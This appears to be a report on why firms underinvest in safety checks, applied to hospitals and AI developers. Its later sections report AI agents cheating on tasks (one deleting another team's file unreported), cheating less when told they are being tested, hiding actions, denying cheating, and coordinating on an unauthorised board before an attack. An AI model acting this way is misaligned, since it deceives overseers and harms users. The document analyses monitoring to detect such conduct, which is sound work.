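| Risk of 2% without spending | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as one more generation | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions, including risks anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP, or about $850 per American per year, in 65% of the runs, but zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. With the baseline's other assumptions unchanged, this happens if the risk is 0.1% or if spending is only a fifth as effective.

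The condition for spending nothing is Deming's rule on a national scale, because both compare the cost of a measure with the loss it can be expected to prevent. Effectiveness is the weakest input in Jones's version. A developer can plant known failures and count how many its monitor catches, but nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of safety work removes. Jones's range for effectiveness is an assumption, so the 65% is how often large spending is justified across that range, not the probability that it is actually justified. The model also treats safety spending as a single item, so it can't be used to decide how to divide the money between prevention and appraisal.

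In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, permanently, to avoid the risk. This holds even with the low estimates of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who is sceptical of such dangers. However, they compare a risky future with one in which the payment has removed the risk completely, so the 10% is a minimum value for complete safety. A programme that removes only part of the risk would be worth less than complete safety.

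Jackson and David Frelinger took a more practical approach in *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, published in October 2025 by RAND, the research organisation where Jackson works. They asked what would have to be true for the benefits of preventing, limiting or responding to AI incidents to justify the costs. They based their scenarios on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, with costs ranging from millions of dollars to billions or more. Even the largest fell well short of a national or global catastrophe.

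This approach suits a budget holder who knows what a programme costs but not how likely the disaster is. Suppose a programme costs $100 million a year and would prevent one in ten of the incidents it targets. When each incident costs $1 billion, the programme pays for itself if there would otherwise be at least one a year. At $10 billion each, one every ten years would be enough, and at $100 billion, one a century. People who disagree about the probability may still agree on whether it is above the break-even figure.

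Those figures depend heavily on the one-in-ten assumption. If the programme prevents only one incident in a hundred, the $10 billion incidents would have to happen every year. The programme may also help with several kinds of incident, and those benefits would add up. Jackson's 2026 paper argues for spending on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from incidents, partly because some accidents will happen despite prevention. Backups and practised emergency plans can reduce the damage from an incident that no test or monitor was designed to catch.

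## Why payment for outputs leaves checking underfunded

A company can know how much checking would be worthwhile and still not pay for it, especially when its customers pay only for what it delivers. Economists and management researchers have described four reasons this can happen: staff neglect work that nobody measures, buyers can't tell checked goods from unchecked ones, courts can't make a company pay for losses larger than its assets, and managers cut prevention budgets because successful prevention has no visible result.

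### Effort follows pay

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Suppose an engineer divides the week between writing code, which the company can measure, and checking it, which the company can't. On top of a salary, the engineer earns a bonus of a₁ for each hour's worth of code and a₂ for each hour's worth of checking. If the two kinds of work are equally tiring, the engineer puts all the effort into whichever earns the larger bonus, and does both only if:

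a₁ = a₂

The company can't reward checking that it can't measure, so the bonus rate for checking, a₂, is zero. Any bonus for code, however small, then leads workers to stop checking. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the employer's best choice in this case is to pay a fixed salary. They assumed that people will do some work without a bonus, and that the result is worthless if the unmeasured task gets no attention.

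In most jobs the two tasks compete only partly. If the company can measure output exactly, their more general formula comes down to this:

best bonus per hour of output = value of that hour − (hours of checking it displaces × value of an hour of checking)

If an extra hour of coding is worth $100 and displaces half an hour of checking worth $150 an hour, the best bonus is $25. If it displaces a full hour of checking, the company should pay no bonus.

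A customer who pays an AI developer by the token is like an employer who rewards engineers only for writing code. Unlike the customer, the employer can measure quality as well as quantity, and can give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people so that a bonus for one doesn't draw effort from the other. A separate checking team solves the problem for the developer's individual engineers, but the developer still has to decide how much of its token revenue to spend on that team.

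### Buyers who cannot judge what they bought

Buyers can judge some qualities before a purchase and others once they use the product. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, drew attention to "credence" qualities, which buyers can't judge even after use without paying for more information. After an appendectomy, for example, a patient feels well whether or not the appendix was diseased, and so doesn't learn which it was. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the similar example of new brake shoes, which work just as well if nothing was wrong with the old ones.

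Protection against rare failures is a credence quality too. Suppose a customer sends the invented assistant 1,000 requests a month. At 10 failures per million requests, the customer will meet a failure about once in 8 years. If checks catch 60% of failures, that becomes about once in 21 years. No customer can tell from experience which of these two services they have. The checks add $0.00105 to the $0.01 it costs to serve a request, so a competitor that drops them can cut its price by 9.5% without losing money. If customers choose by price, the careful developer has to do the same or lose customers.

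Credence qualities can lead to too much work as well as too little. A garage that both diagnoses and repairs cars can sell repairs nobody needs, and a company that charged separately for each safety check would be similarly tempted to sell unnecessary checks. Too little checking is more likely when one price covers everything and the seller keeps whatever it saves.

### Losses larger than the company

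Liability law ought to correct this by making companies pay for the harm they cause, but it works only up to the limit of what they own. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, compared the care that is best for society with the care that such a company will choose. If care costs x, the chance of an accident is p(x) and the loss is L, society does best to minimise:

x + p(x) × L

A company with assets of y, where y is less than L, will never pay more than y. If it is risk-neutral, it will therefore minimise roughly x + p(x) × y.

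In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 could cause a loss of $100,000. Suppose a precaution costs $2,500 and lowers the chance of that accident from 10% to 4%, which saves society $6,000 on average. Under strict liability, which makes the injurer pay for every accident, the precaution saves the injurer only 6% of $30,000, or $1,800, so the injurer won't buy it. Under a negligence rule, someone who took proper care owes nothing, so the precaution saves the injurer the whole expected payment of 10% of $30,000, or $3,000, and is worth buying. Shavell found that, in general, a negligence rule gives companies with limited assets a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does. However, a court must then find out what care the company took, so an AI developer would need to keep records of its checks.

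Insurance doesn't automatically close the gap. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim, and many people in that position therefore rationally go without. If they do buy cover and the insurer can't observe their precautions, they may take even less care than before.

Companies can also deliberately shield their assets from liability claims. When it became clear that the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 would in effect remove the dollar limits on liability for oil spills, shippers and cargo owners began looking for ways to reduce their exposure.

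### Prevention that leaves nothing to see

Even a company that bears the whole loss may underfund prevention. Repenning and Sterman's *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), which takes its title from an engineer at a car manufacturer, models why so many improvement programmes fail. It draws on a decade of research, including more than a dozen detailed company cases.

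In the model, output depends on the hours people work and on the capability of the process, meaning how much usable output each hour yields. Capability grows when people spend time on maintenance, training and fixing the causes of defects, and it decays when they don't. If output falls short of the target, managers can ask people to work more or to improve the process. Working more helps at once, while improving the process takes months, or years for something as complex as product development.

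Under pressure, people first work longer. When they run out of hours, they skip maintenance and training. Output rises again, because those hours go into production and capability hasn't yet fallen. When capability does fall, the shortfall returns and managers press harder. Repenning and Sterman call this cycle the capability trap. The cycle can also run in the other direction, since a more capable process leaves people more time to improve it, but in most of the companies they studied, capability declined.

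Suppose a safety reviewer works 40 hours a week, spending eight hours updating guidance and test cases and 32 reviewing flagged requests at 10 an hour, or 320 a week. If the manager cancels the updating, the reviewer can handle 400 requests a week at first. Suppose outdated guidance then slows the work by 5% a month. After three months the weekly total is still above 320, so a manager who judged the change then would call it a success. The total drops below 320 after five months and reaches about 216 after a year.

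Managers also draw the wrong lesson from the early gain. Repenning and Sterman describe a team that needs six more hours of productive work per person each week. Staff gain two of those hours by taking fewer breaks and four by quietly dropping training and improvement work. The manager sees all six extra hours, concludes that staff had been slacking, and overestimates the effect of pressure by a factor of three. Staff who hide their shortcuts make the mistake harder to discover.

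### Complications and hospital margins

Medicine is a good place to test these ideas, because hospitals keep detailed accounts and insurers often pay them for each treatment. *Relationship between occurrence of surgical complications and hospital finances* (Eappen et al., 2013) covers all 34,256 inpatient operations performed in 2010 by a non-profit group of 12 hospitals in the southern United States. Complications followed 1,820 of the operations, or 5.3%. The table shows the average contribution margin per patient, which is revenue minus the costs that vary with treatment, such as drugs and supplies.

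| Who paid | With complications | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $55,953 | $16,936 | +$39,017 |
| Medicare, the public insurer for older people | $3,629 | $1,880 | +$1,749 |
| All patients | $15,726 | $7,642 | +$8,084 |

Complications lowered the margin on patients who paid for themselves or had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, but these two groups made up only about a tenth of patients. Based on the overall difference, the hospitals would have lost about $7.4 million a year in contribution margin if they had prevented half of the complications and left the freed beds empty.

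The result reverses once the accounts include fixed costs such as buildings and permanent staff. Hospitals then lost an average of $6,422 on each of the same patients with complications and earned $1,013 on each patient without them. Later studies that counted total costs agree. Haidar, Vazquez and Medic, who work for the hospital equipment seller Philips, examined 74,103 Medicare claims from 2016 to 2020 in *Impact of surgical complications on hospital costs and revenues*. Complications raised the average payment from $16,641 to $34,664, but raised the hospital's cost from $16,158 to $39,357. Independent evidence supports their finding. *The impact of complications following open colectomy on hospital finances* compared 50 matched pairs of bowel-surgery patients and found that complications cost the hospital about $14,000 each under Medicare payment. *From morbidity reduction to cost-effectiveness*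 reports that severe complications of liver operations reduced profit by a median of €6,640.

These results are consistent with the contribution margins. In the Medicare claims, complications added $23,199 to costs and $18,023 to payments. If more than about 22% of the added cost was fixed, a complication still left the hospital with more cash in the short run, because the hospital would have paid the fixed part anyway.

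The financial value of prevention to a hospital therefore depends on whether it can fill the bed again. In the Medicare claims, patients with complications stayed 12.4 days and others 4.0, so one complication takes up a bed for about as long as three ordinary patients. At the average margins in the table, three patients without complications bring in $22,926 and one patient with them brings in $15,726, so prevention benefits a hospital that is full but not one that is half empty. For privately insured patients, however, three ordinary operations bring in $50,808, less than the $55,953 from one complicated case, so even a full hospital loses money by preventing the complication. This calculation is rough because it combines stays from one study with margins from another.

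Patients who develop complications also tend to be sicker to begin with, so the complications don't account for all of the difference in the table. The studies are good evidence that payment per treatment can weaken or reverse the financial reason to prevent failures. Because none of them measured what hospitals spent on checking, they are only indirect evidence that hospitals respond by checking less.

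### Savings that go to someone else

A quality programme can save money overall and still lose money for the organisation that runs it. Sheila Leatherman, Donald Berwick and colleagues looked for programmes with a "business case", meaning that whoever invests gets a positive return within a reasonable time. The Commonwealth Fund (2003), which supported their study, summarises several of the cases:

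- **Cholesterol.** Henry Ford Health System in Detroit monitored patients' use of statins and raised the share who reached their target level from 53% to 84%. The heart attacks it prevented would mostly have come years later, when someone else might be caring for those patients.
- **Diabetes.** Health plans in Minneapolis and Buffalo introduced treatment guidelines, screening and reminders. One plan projected a net benefit of only $75 per patient over ten years, even though it expected savings to exceed costs by $1,500 in the tenth year alone.
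- **Smoking.** A Seattle health plan's programme reduced smoking by 30%, but the plan couldn't identify a predictable return on its investment.

The $75 gain in the diabetes figures depends on patients staying with the plan. If 10% left each year, only about 39% would remain in year ten. The plan would have paid the early costs for everyone but collected the late savings on a minority, so the gain would become a loss. Other insurers, or Medicare, would receive the rest of the savings.

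The Health Foundation's *Does improving quality save money* (2009), a wider review, similarly found that costs and benefits are spread over time and between different parties. It also found that some effective programmes cost more than they save. Weak returns are therefore not always caused by the payment system, since some improvements are worth buying for patients' sake even though they will never pay for themselves.

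Small delays can stop a programme when payment depends on volume. The National Academies' *Creating a Business Case for QIR* describes an electronic record system that took an extra 30 seconds per patient. A doctor seeing 40 patients a day would lose 20 minutes, which was not sustainable when care was paid for by the visit. In the same publication, James Bagian, then director of patient safety at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, argued that quality improvement has a business case. His department pays for veterans' care and provides much of it, often for decades, so it keeps more of the savings than a typical hospital does.

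### Factories and service companies

The clearest industrial evidence for the capability trap comes from maintenance, which is preventive work. In 1991 the chemicals company Du Pont found that, relative to the value of its plants, it spent 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, but its equipment was available 10–15% less of the time. Repenning and Sterman trace such problems to cost cuts that began after the 1973 oil crisis. Managers had to repair broken equipment, so they saved money on planned maintenance. Breakdowns then increased and took mechanics away from the planned maintenance that remained.

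A team at Du Pont turned a model of this process into a role-playing game, which let employees experience years of decline in a few hours. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that hadn't. The plants were not assigned at random, so better managers may explain part of the difference. Company-wide job cuts later weakened the programme despite its results.

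BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, which would have ended many programmes, but managers had learned from the game to expect this. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. One team spent $5,000 to stop the refinery burning off butane, a fix its members had known how to make for eight years, and saved $1.5 million a year. The refinery valued the whole programme at $43 million a year, for a cost of $320,000. That estimate comes largely from people who ran the programme, and part of the gain may have come from employees' fear of closure after BP announced in 1996 that it would shut the site.

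Evidence about appraisal is thinner and more mixed. At Lima, the instruments that analysed the product as it flowed had worked only 75% of the time, and staff didn't trust them. After the programme they worked 97% of the time. In product development, Repenning and Sterman found engineers who hid known defects at weekly reviews, hoping a colleague's defects would be discovered first. They called the meetings the "liars' club". A company can pay for such reviews in full and still learn very little from them.

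Holmstrom and Milgrom offer evidence that paying for output can increase checking. Piece rates, which pay workers for each item they make, are fairly rare in manufacturing, and employers who use them often monitor quality carefully. Paying for output leads these employers to spend more on inspection, because they can inspect the goods and would suffer from the bad ones. Contracts for commercial buildings often reward punctual completion, while those for home renovation rarely do. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to commercial buyers' greater ability to specify and monitor quality, though they accept that homeowners' frequent changes of plan could also explain it.

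A flat checking budget can reflect the kind of learning Ittner described in factories, so it doesn't prove by itself that there is a problem.

### When reputation and disclosure help

If buyers eventually notice poor quality, a company can lose more from cutting corners than it saves. The economist Carl Shapiro worked out in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) how much more. A company keeps its quality up only if good quality earns it a price above cost, and the necessary premium depends on how long buyers take to notice a decline. With an interest rate r and a delay of T years:

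smallest sufficient premium = saving from lower quality × ((1 + r)ᵀ − 1)

The invented assistant's developer could save $10,500 a day by dropping its checks. At 10% interest, a premium of $1,050 a day above full cost would be enough to keep the checks in place if customers noticed their absence within a year. If customers took ten years to notice, the premium would have to be about $16,700 a day, and if they never noticed, no premium would be enough. Reputation therefore does much more to protect qualities that buyers can see than to protect credence qualities.

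Sellers can also advertise heavily to show that they expect customers to come back. *Regulating Product Communication* notes that this argument applies where people buy repeatedly and quality persists. A developer that replaces its model every ten weeks has repeat customers, but a good record with one version is weaker evidence of the next version's quality.

Disclosure is meant to shorten the delay by showing buyers the quality before they purchase. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post hygiene grades in their windows. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that inspection scores rose, that restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. The study became a standard argument for disclosure.

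In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the illness figures using more data. Southern California had its largest recorded salmonella outbreak shortly before grading began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. Neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement. The 20% fall is therefore not good evidence that the grades made food safer. The customer response is a separate finding, and it still suggests that buyers will reward a check whose result they can see. But scores can rise because restaurants get cleaner or because inspectors get more lenient, so a programme that publishes grades needs an independent measure of harm.

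### A checklist for expecting underinvestment

| Question | Expect too little checking if | Expect less of a problem if |
|---|---|---|
| What does the buyer pay for? | Units delivered, checked or not | Checks, or results the buyer can verify |
| Can buyers recognise failures? | Failures are rare, hidden or slow to appear | Failures are obvious and buyers can trace them to the seller |
| Who bears the loss? | Strangers, or customers who can't recover it | The seller, or customers who can claim it back |
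| Could the seller pay for its worst failure? | The loss would exceed its assets and insurance | It could pay in full, or its insurer checks its precautions |
| Who gets the savings, and when? | Another organisation, or a later manager | The organisation that paid, within a few years |
| What happens when output falls behind? | Staff take time from checking and upkeep | Checking has its own staff and protected hours |
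| What would a bad reputation cost? | Little, because margins are thin or sales are one-off | A lasting price premium from repeat customers |

The answers can't be summed into a score, because one of them can outweigh the others. If most of the harm falls on strangers, even well-informed and loyal customers may not pay to prevent it. But payment by the unit alone is a weak reason to expect underinvestment. The brake-hose maker sells by the hose, but if a car manufacturer buys the hoses, tests every shipment and charges the maker for recalls, the maker has strong reasons to test the hoses before shipping them.

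The checklist shows only where underinvestment is likely. Even a company with several answers in the middle column may be spending more on some checks than they save, as the developer of the invented assistant did on human reviewers.

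## Whether AI developers and users spend too little on checking

A company can check enough even if it has strong incentives to check too little. To show that it underinvests, someone has to identify checks it could have made and estimate what they would have cost and prevented.

### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence of underspending is a check that would save more than it costs but nobody carries out. Another sign is that spending on checks falls when competition rises. A rival's launch doesn't make a company's own failures less harmful, so a company that tests less because of one is protecting its sales at the expense of the people those failures harm. But spending can also fall because checks get cheaper.

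Failures that a cheap check would have caught are also evidence of spending too little on checking, but weaker evidence than they seem in hindsight. Suppose a test costs $1,000 per release and would have prevented a failure that cost $500,000. If only one release in 1,000 has that fault, the test saves an average of $500 per release, which is less than it costs.

The share of spending that goes to safety does not by itself show whether a developer checks enough. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research compute, which could reflect neglect or efficiency. A developer that makes its classifiers more than twenty times cheaper, as Anthropic did, will spend a smaller share on them without checking any less. A high share, such as the 20% of its compute that OpenAI pledged to alignment research in 2023, would not prove that a company checks enough either.

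### Hospitals and other users

The best figures on users come from US hospitals. Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Health Affairs*, found that 65% of these hospitals used predictive models, programs that use a patient's records to estimate, for example, the risk of a sudden decline. Of the hospitals using them, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested for bias. About a quarter of all US hospitals were therefore using models without having tested their accuracy locally.

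These models affect treatment as well as paperwork. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works, 92% of the hospitals with models used them to predict how inpatients' health would develop, 79% to identify high-risk outpatients, and about half for scheduling. Local tests matter because a model that works well on the patients its developer had data for can work badly on others.

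Hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system were more likely to test their models. But 79% of the hospitals with models got them from their electronic records supplier. Nong told the University of Minnesota that hospitals with fewer resources buy products "off the shelf" that may not suit local patients. If so, these hospitals need local tests more than others do but are less likely to run them.

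Some of these hospitals may still have a sound financial reason to skip local testing. A test costs about the same however many patients a hospital has. Suppose it costs $40,000, one purchased model in five fits local patients badly, and a bad fit costs $20 for every patient the model scores. If the hospital can fix any problem it finds, the test saves $4 per patient on average and breaks even at 10,000 patients. A hospital with 30,000 patients should run the test, but one with 4,000 would lose $24,000 on average. Five hospitals of that size with similar patients could share one test and together come out $40,000 ahead on average, so they would be underinvesting if nobody organised it.

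The link between operating margins and testing is harder to justify, because a bad prediction harms a patient just as much in a hospital with low margins. Margins may partly be a proxy for something else, such as having data scientists on staff.

The gap between accuracy and bias tests is also suspicious. At least 17% of the hospitals with models had tested for accuracy but not for bias, although much of a bias test is comparing the predictions used to test accuracy across groups of patients. The extra check should often have cost these hospitals little, except where some groups were too small to give a clear result.

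All this makes the hospital figures fairly strong evidence of too little checking, but the study didn't measure how many of the untested models worked badly or what harm they did. The data are also getting old, since they come from a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

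Stanford HAI reports a survey of businesses in general about obstacles to "responsible AI", a broad term that covers privacy and fairness as well as safety. The most common obstacles were gaps in knowledge (59%), budget constraints (48%) and uncertainty about regulation (41%). Almost any department will say that its budget is too small, so the budget figure is weak evidence that more spending would be worthwhile. The knowledge gaps may matter more to a funder, because a company that doesn't know what to test can't make good use of a larger testing budget until it has hired or trained someone who does.

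More encouragingly, the same survey found that the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year, and that jobs in AI governance grew by 17% in 2025. But a policy costs little to write, and a company can have one without running any monitors.

### What developers publish

Developers rarely publish what they spend on safety, so *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares their publications instead. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Given only the titles, a Gemini model estimated the probability that each publication was about safety. The analysis then rounded these estimates to yes or no and fitted a trend for each company.

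Safety's share rose at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind, but fell clearly at Anthropic. The article concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rests mostly on its output around 2023, but concedes that its product teams may just have started posting more. For example, a company that goes from 10 safety posts out of 20 to 12 out of 40 has published more safety work, but its safety share has dropped from 50% to 30%.

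The sample is also small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so one more or fewer about safety changes a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points. The count left out a separate site where Anthropic puts many alignment results, and leading developers keep much of their capability research secret. DeepMind's index lists papers, which are not comparable with posts on a company's front page, and many of them cover science unrelated to chatbots.

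Even a perfect count would be poor evidence about appraisal, because monitoring customers' traffic and reviewing flagged requests rarely lead to publications. A company could double its reviewers without changing its share. The count gives no good reason to think that any of the three companies spends too little on checking, or that one spends less than another.

The gaps in what developers publish are more informative. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers report results on capability tests, but reporting on responsible-AI tests remains sparse. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. Companies may be running tests without publishing the results, so this isn't direct evidence of low spending, but it leaves customers with little basis for judging how careful a developer is.

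### Cheating by models on sale

Independent tests can show differences that developers don't disclose. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. It has 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by cheating. The published reward-hacking rate is the share of runs with cheating, averaged across 25 scenarios.

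Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The rates for some of the 20 models were:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
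| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. Sol has a low rate even though it is the cheaper of the two OpenAI models in the table, so a low rate doesn't require a developer's most expensive model.

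That makes the tracker good evidence that some developers could have made their models cheat much less. It is weaker evidence about appraisal, because training largely determines how readily a model cheats, and training is prevention. The developer of a model that cheats in most runs either didn't test for this or tested and released the model despite the result. Only the first would mean that the developer spent too little on checking.

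The ranking also depends on the kind of failure. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A developer can neglect one kind of failure and handle another well, which a single safety score would not show.

A customer's choice of model affects how much checking is worth buying. Suppose one task in 200 gives a coding agent a chance to cheat like those in the tests, and each cheat costs $100. A monitor that costs five cents a task and catches 60% of cheats breaks even at about 8 cheats per 10,000 tasks. A model that takes 62.8% of its chances to cheat will do so about 31 times in 10,000 tasks, so the monitor is well worth buying. A model that takes 0.8% of its chances will cheat less than once, and the monitor will cost about twenty times what it saves.

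A customer shouldn't cancel the monitor because of a good test score, however, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's hardly changed. This was a quick experiment in one environment. On peralice's unfinished benchmark, Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2, although the two were level on Gray Swan's test.

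Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. Its figures suggest that outside attack testing is affordable. It has paid a little over $1 million in prizes for public competitions that produced 8.5 million conversations with models, or about 12 cents per conversation before staff and computing costs.

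### Failures that routine monitoring could have caught

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and tried to hide something. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring "could catch all of them if applied".

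This is weaker evidence of underinvestment than it seems, because the list contains only incidents that somebody noticed. Someone was also already checking in many of these cases. METR found 18 of them in its own tests, and 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which describe the developer's tests of its models. The list shows that cheap monitoring works on the failures people know about, but it doesn't show how much agent activity went unmonitored.

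The UK's AI Security Institute has shown how such monitoring can work at scale. Its researchers used an AI monitor to read the complete record of each agent's reasoning and actions during security tests. They revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and ran it on known cases of cheating to see how many it missed. Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) that all five leading models the institute tested had cheated and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. Asking an agent whether it followed the rules is therefore a poor substitute for reading its logs.

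OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board before they attacked Hugging Face in July, and Faisal puts its traffic at more than 70,000 messages. Checking all of them with the invented assistant's second classifier, at $0.003 per check, would have cost about $210. But OpenAI didn't know the board existed and would have had to monitor all of the agents' activity to find it. That would have cost far more than $210, though perhaps still less than the $400,000 of computing that METR used to investigate afterwards.

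In the clearest case, Anthropic's weapons classifiers didn't run on about 133 million exchanges with contractors over nearly a year. Anthropic already had the classifiers and thought them worth running on customers' traffic. Contractors may be less likely than the public to seek a weapon, which makes checking them less valuable, but that wasn't why the company left the gap open. Nobody had the job of comparing the list of traffic sources with the list of monitored ones. That comparison would have cost very little, so a larger safety budget might not have closed the gap.

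### Evidence that developers do pay

Developers have some commercial reasons to pay for safety. In the registration statement for its share offering, Anthropic told investors that its safety work attracts business customers and that it has delayed releases for safety reasons. A company can face legal claims for misleading investors, so these statements deserve more weight than an advertisement. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated public purpose. They can therefore fund checks that don't pay for themselves, though this duty doesn't specify how many.

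The claim that safety attracts customers is more plausible for failures they can see than for rare harm to strangers. Safety measures can also put customers off, as when some of Anthropic's customers avoided Fable because its misuse monitoring required data storage. A delayed release shows that a company was willing to give up some revenue, but not whether it gave up enough.

Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's "willingness to pay real costs for safety". If he is right, the company may spend more on safety than it wants to emphasize to shareholders. But that would also suggest that it expects investors to see such spending as a drawback, which fits badly with the idea that safety is good for business. This is one commentator's reading of the tone of a legal document, and it doesn't show how much Anthropic spends.

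He also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators inside the company, but would slow its development only if the whole industry did. This is the best hint in the filing of pressure from competitors, but it concerns the pace of development and doesn't show that Anthropic has cut back on checking. A lack of cash probably wouldn't explain any cutbacks, since by his account the company had $131 billion on hand, although its commitments to buy compute are several times larger.

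Outside checking has grown too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site on the company's premises. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The pilot still adds to appraisal, but it began four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, so it can't show that OpenAI was spending enough before.

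The falling cost of monitoring is the most ambiguous evidence against the claim that developers and users spend too little on checking. A developer can check more for the same money, so lower spending doesn't necessarily mean too little checking. But by the break-even rule, the lower cost also makes checking worthwhile on traffic where failures are rarer. A developer has less reason to leave off a weapons classifier when it adds about 1% to the cost of computing than when it added 23.7%.

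### What data would decide it

Underinvestment in appraisal is likely in at least some places, and the case is better for hospitals than for the leading AI developers. For developers, there is good evidence of particular gaps but no public measurement of whether their total spending on checks is too low. Different data would settle each point:

| Evidence so far | Support for too little appraisal | Data that would decide it |
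|---|---|---|
| Hospitals' untested models | Fairly strong | Local tests at a random sample of the hospitals that skip them, with the harm found |
| Businesses' reported obstacles | Weak | Which tests they would add with more money, and what those tests save elsewhere |
| Safety's share of publications | Almost none | Each developer's spending on checks per million requests |
| Cheating rates | Weak, but strong for prevention at some developers | The developers' own test results from before release |
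| Known agent incidents | Moderate | The share of agent activity that each developer monitored at the time |
| Anthropic's unmonitored exchanges | Strong for that gap | Similar searches for gaps at other developers |

No developer has published the figures needed to show whether competition reduces checking. These figures would include the hours and computing used to test each release, and the tests that staff planned but dropped. An analyst could compare releases that closely followed a rival's launch with releases that didn't. If the first group had fewer tests and more failures after launch, cheaper testing would be unlikely to explain the difference.

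Outsiders can't yet count on getting such records. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about how they monitored their internal agents, but each company could remove information about itself or withdraw unannounced. Companies with poor monitoring have the most reason to withdraw, so voluntary figures will tend to make monitoring look better than it is.

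A developer can largely find out whether it spends too little on checking by running a monitor over past tasks that nobody checked. At five cents a task, monitoring 100,000 tasks would cost $5,000. If each failure costs $100, the monitor would have paid for itself by catching 50 real failures, not counting the staff time to confirm them. If it catches 200, the developer has been spending too little on that check, even if a large share of its budget goes to safety.

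## Reserving part of the company's own budget and compute

A company can protect its safety budget by setting aside money or compute in advance. Manufacturers have done this for quality work through reports to top management, warranty reserves and reinvested savings. Most proposals for AI developers involve reserving a share of compute.

### How manufacturers protect quality budgets

Crosby's quality-cost figures at ITT gave top managers a number they could compare with profit. For a company with $100 million in revenue and $8 million in profit, ITT's starting figure of about 25% of revenue would mean $25 million in quality costs, about three times the profit. A director who sees that has a reason to defend the training budget when a department wants to cut it. But reporting the figure doesn't reserve any money, and it stops protecting the budget when directors lose interest.

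A warranty reserve is a stronger incentive because it affects reported profit. When a manufacturer sells goods under warranty, accounting rules generally require it to estimate future claims and record them as an expense in the year of the sale. Suppose the brake-hose maker sells 10,000 defective hoses a year, each leads to a $100 claim two years later, and the company spends $100,000 on training that halves the defects. With a reserve, the $500,000 drop in expected claims appears in this year's accounts alongside the training expense, instead of two years later, so the manager who paid for the training gets the credit. The company can record the lower estimate only if its auditors accept it, which gives it a reason to pay for good tests.

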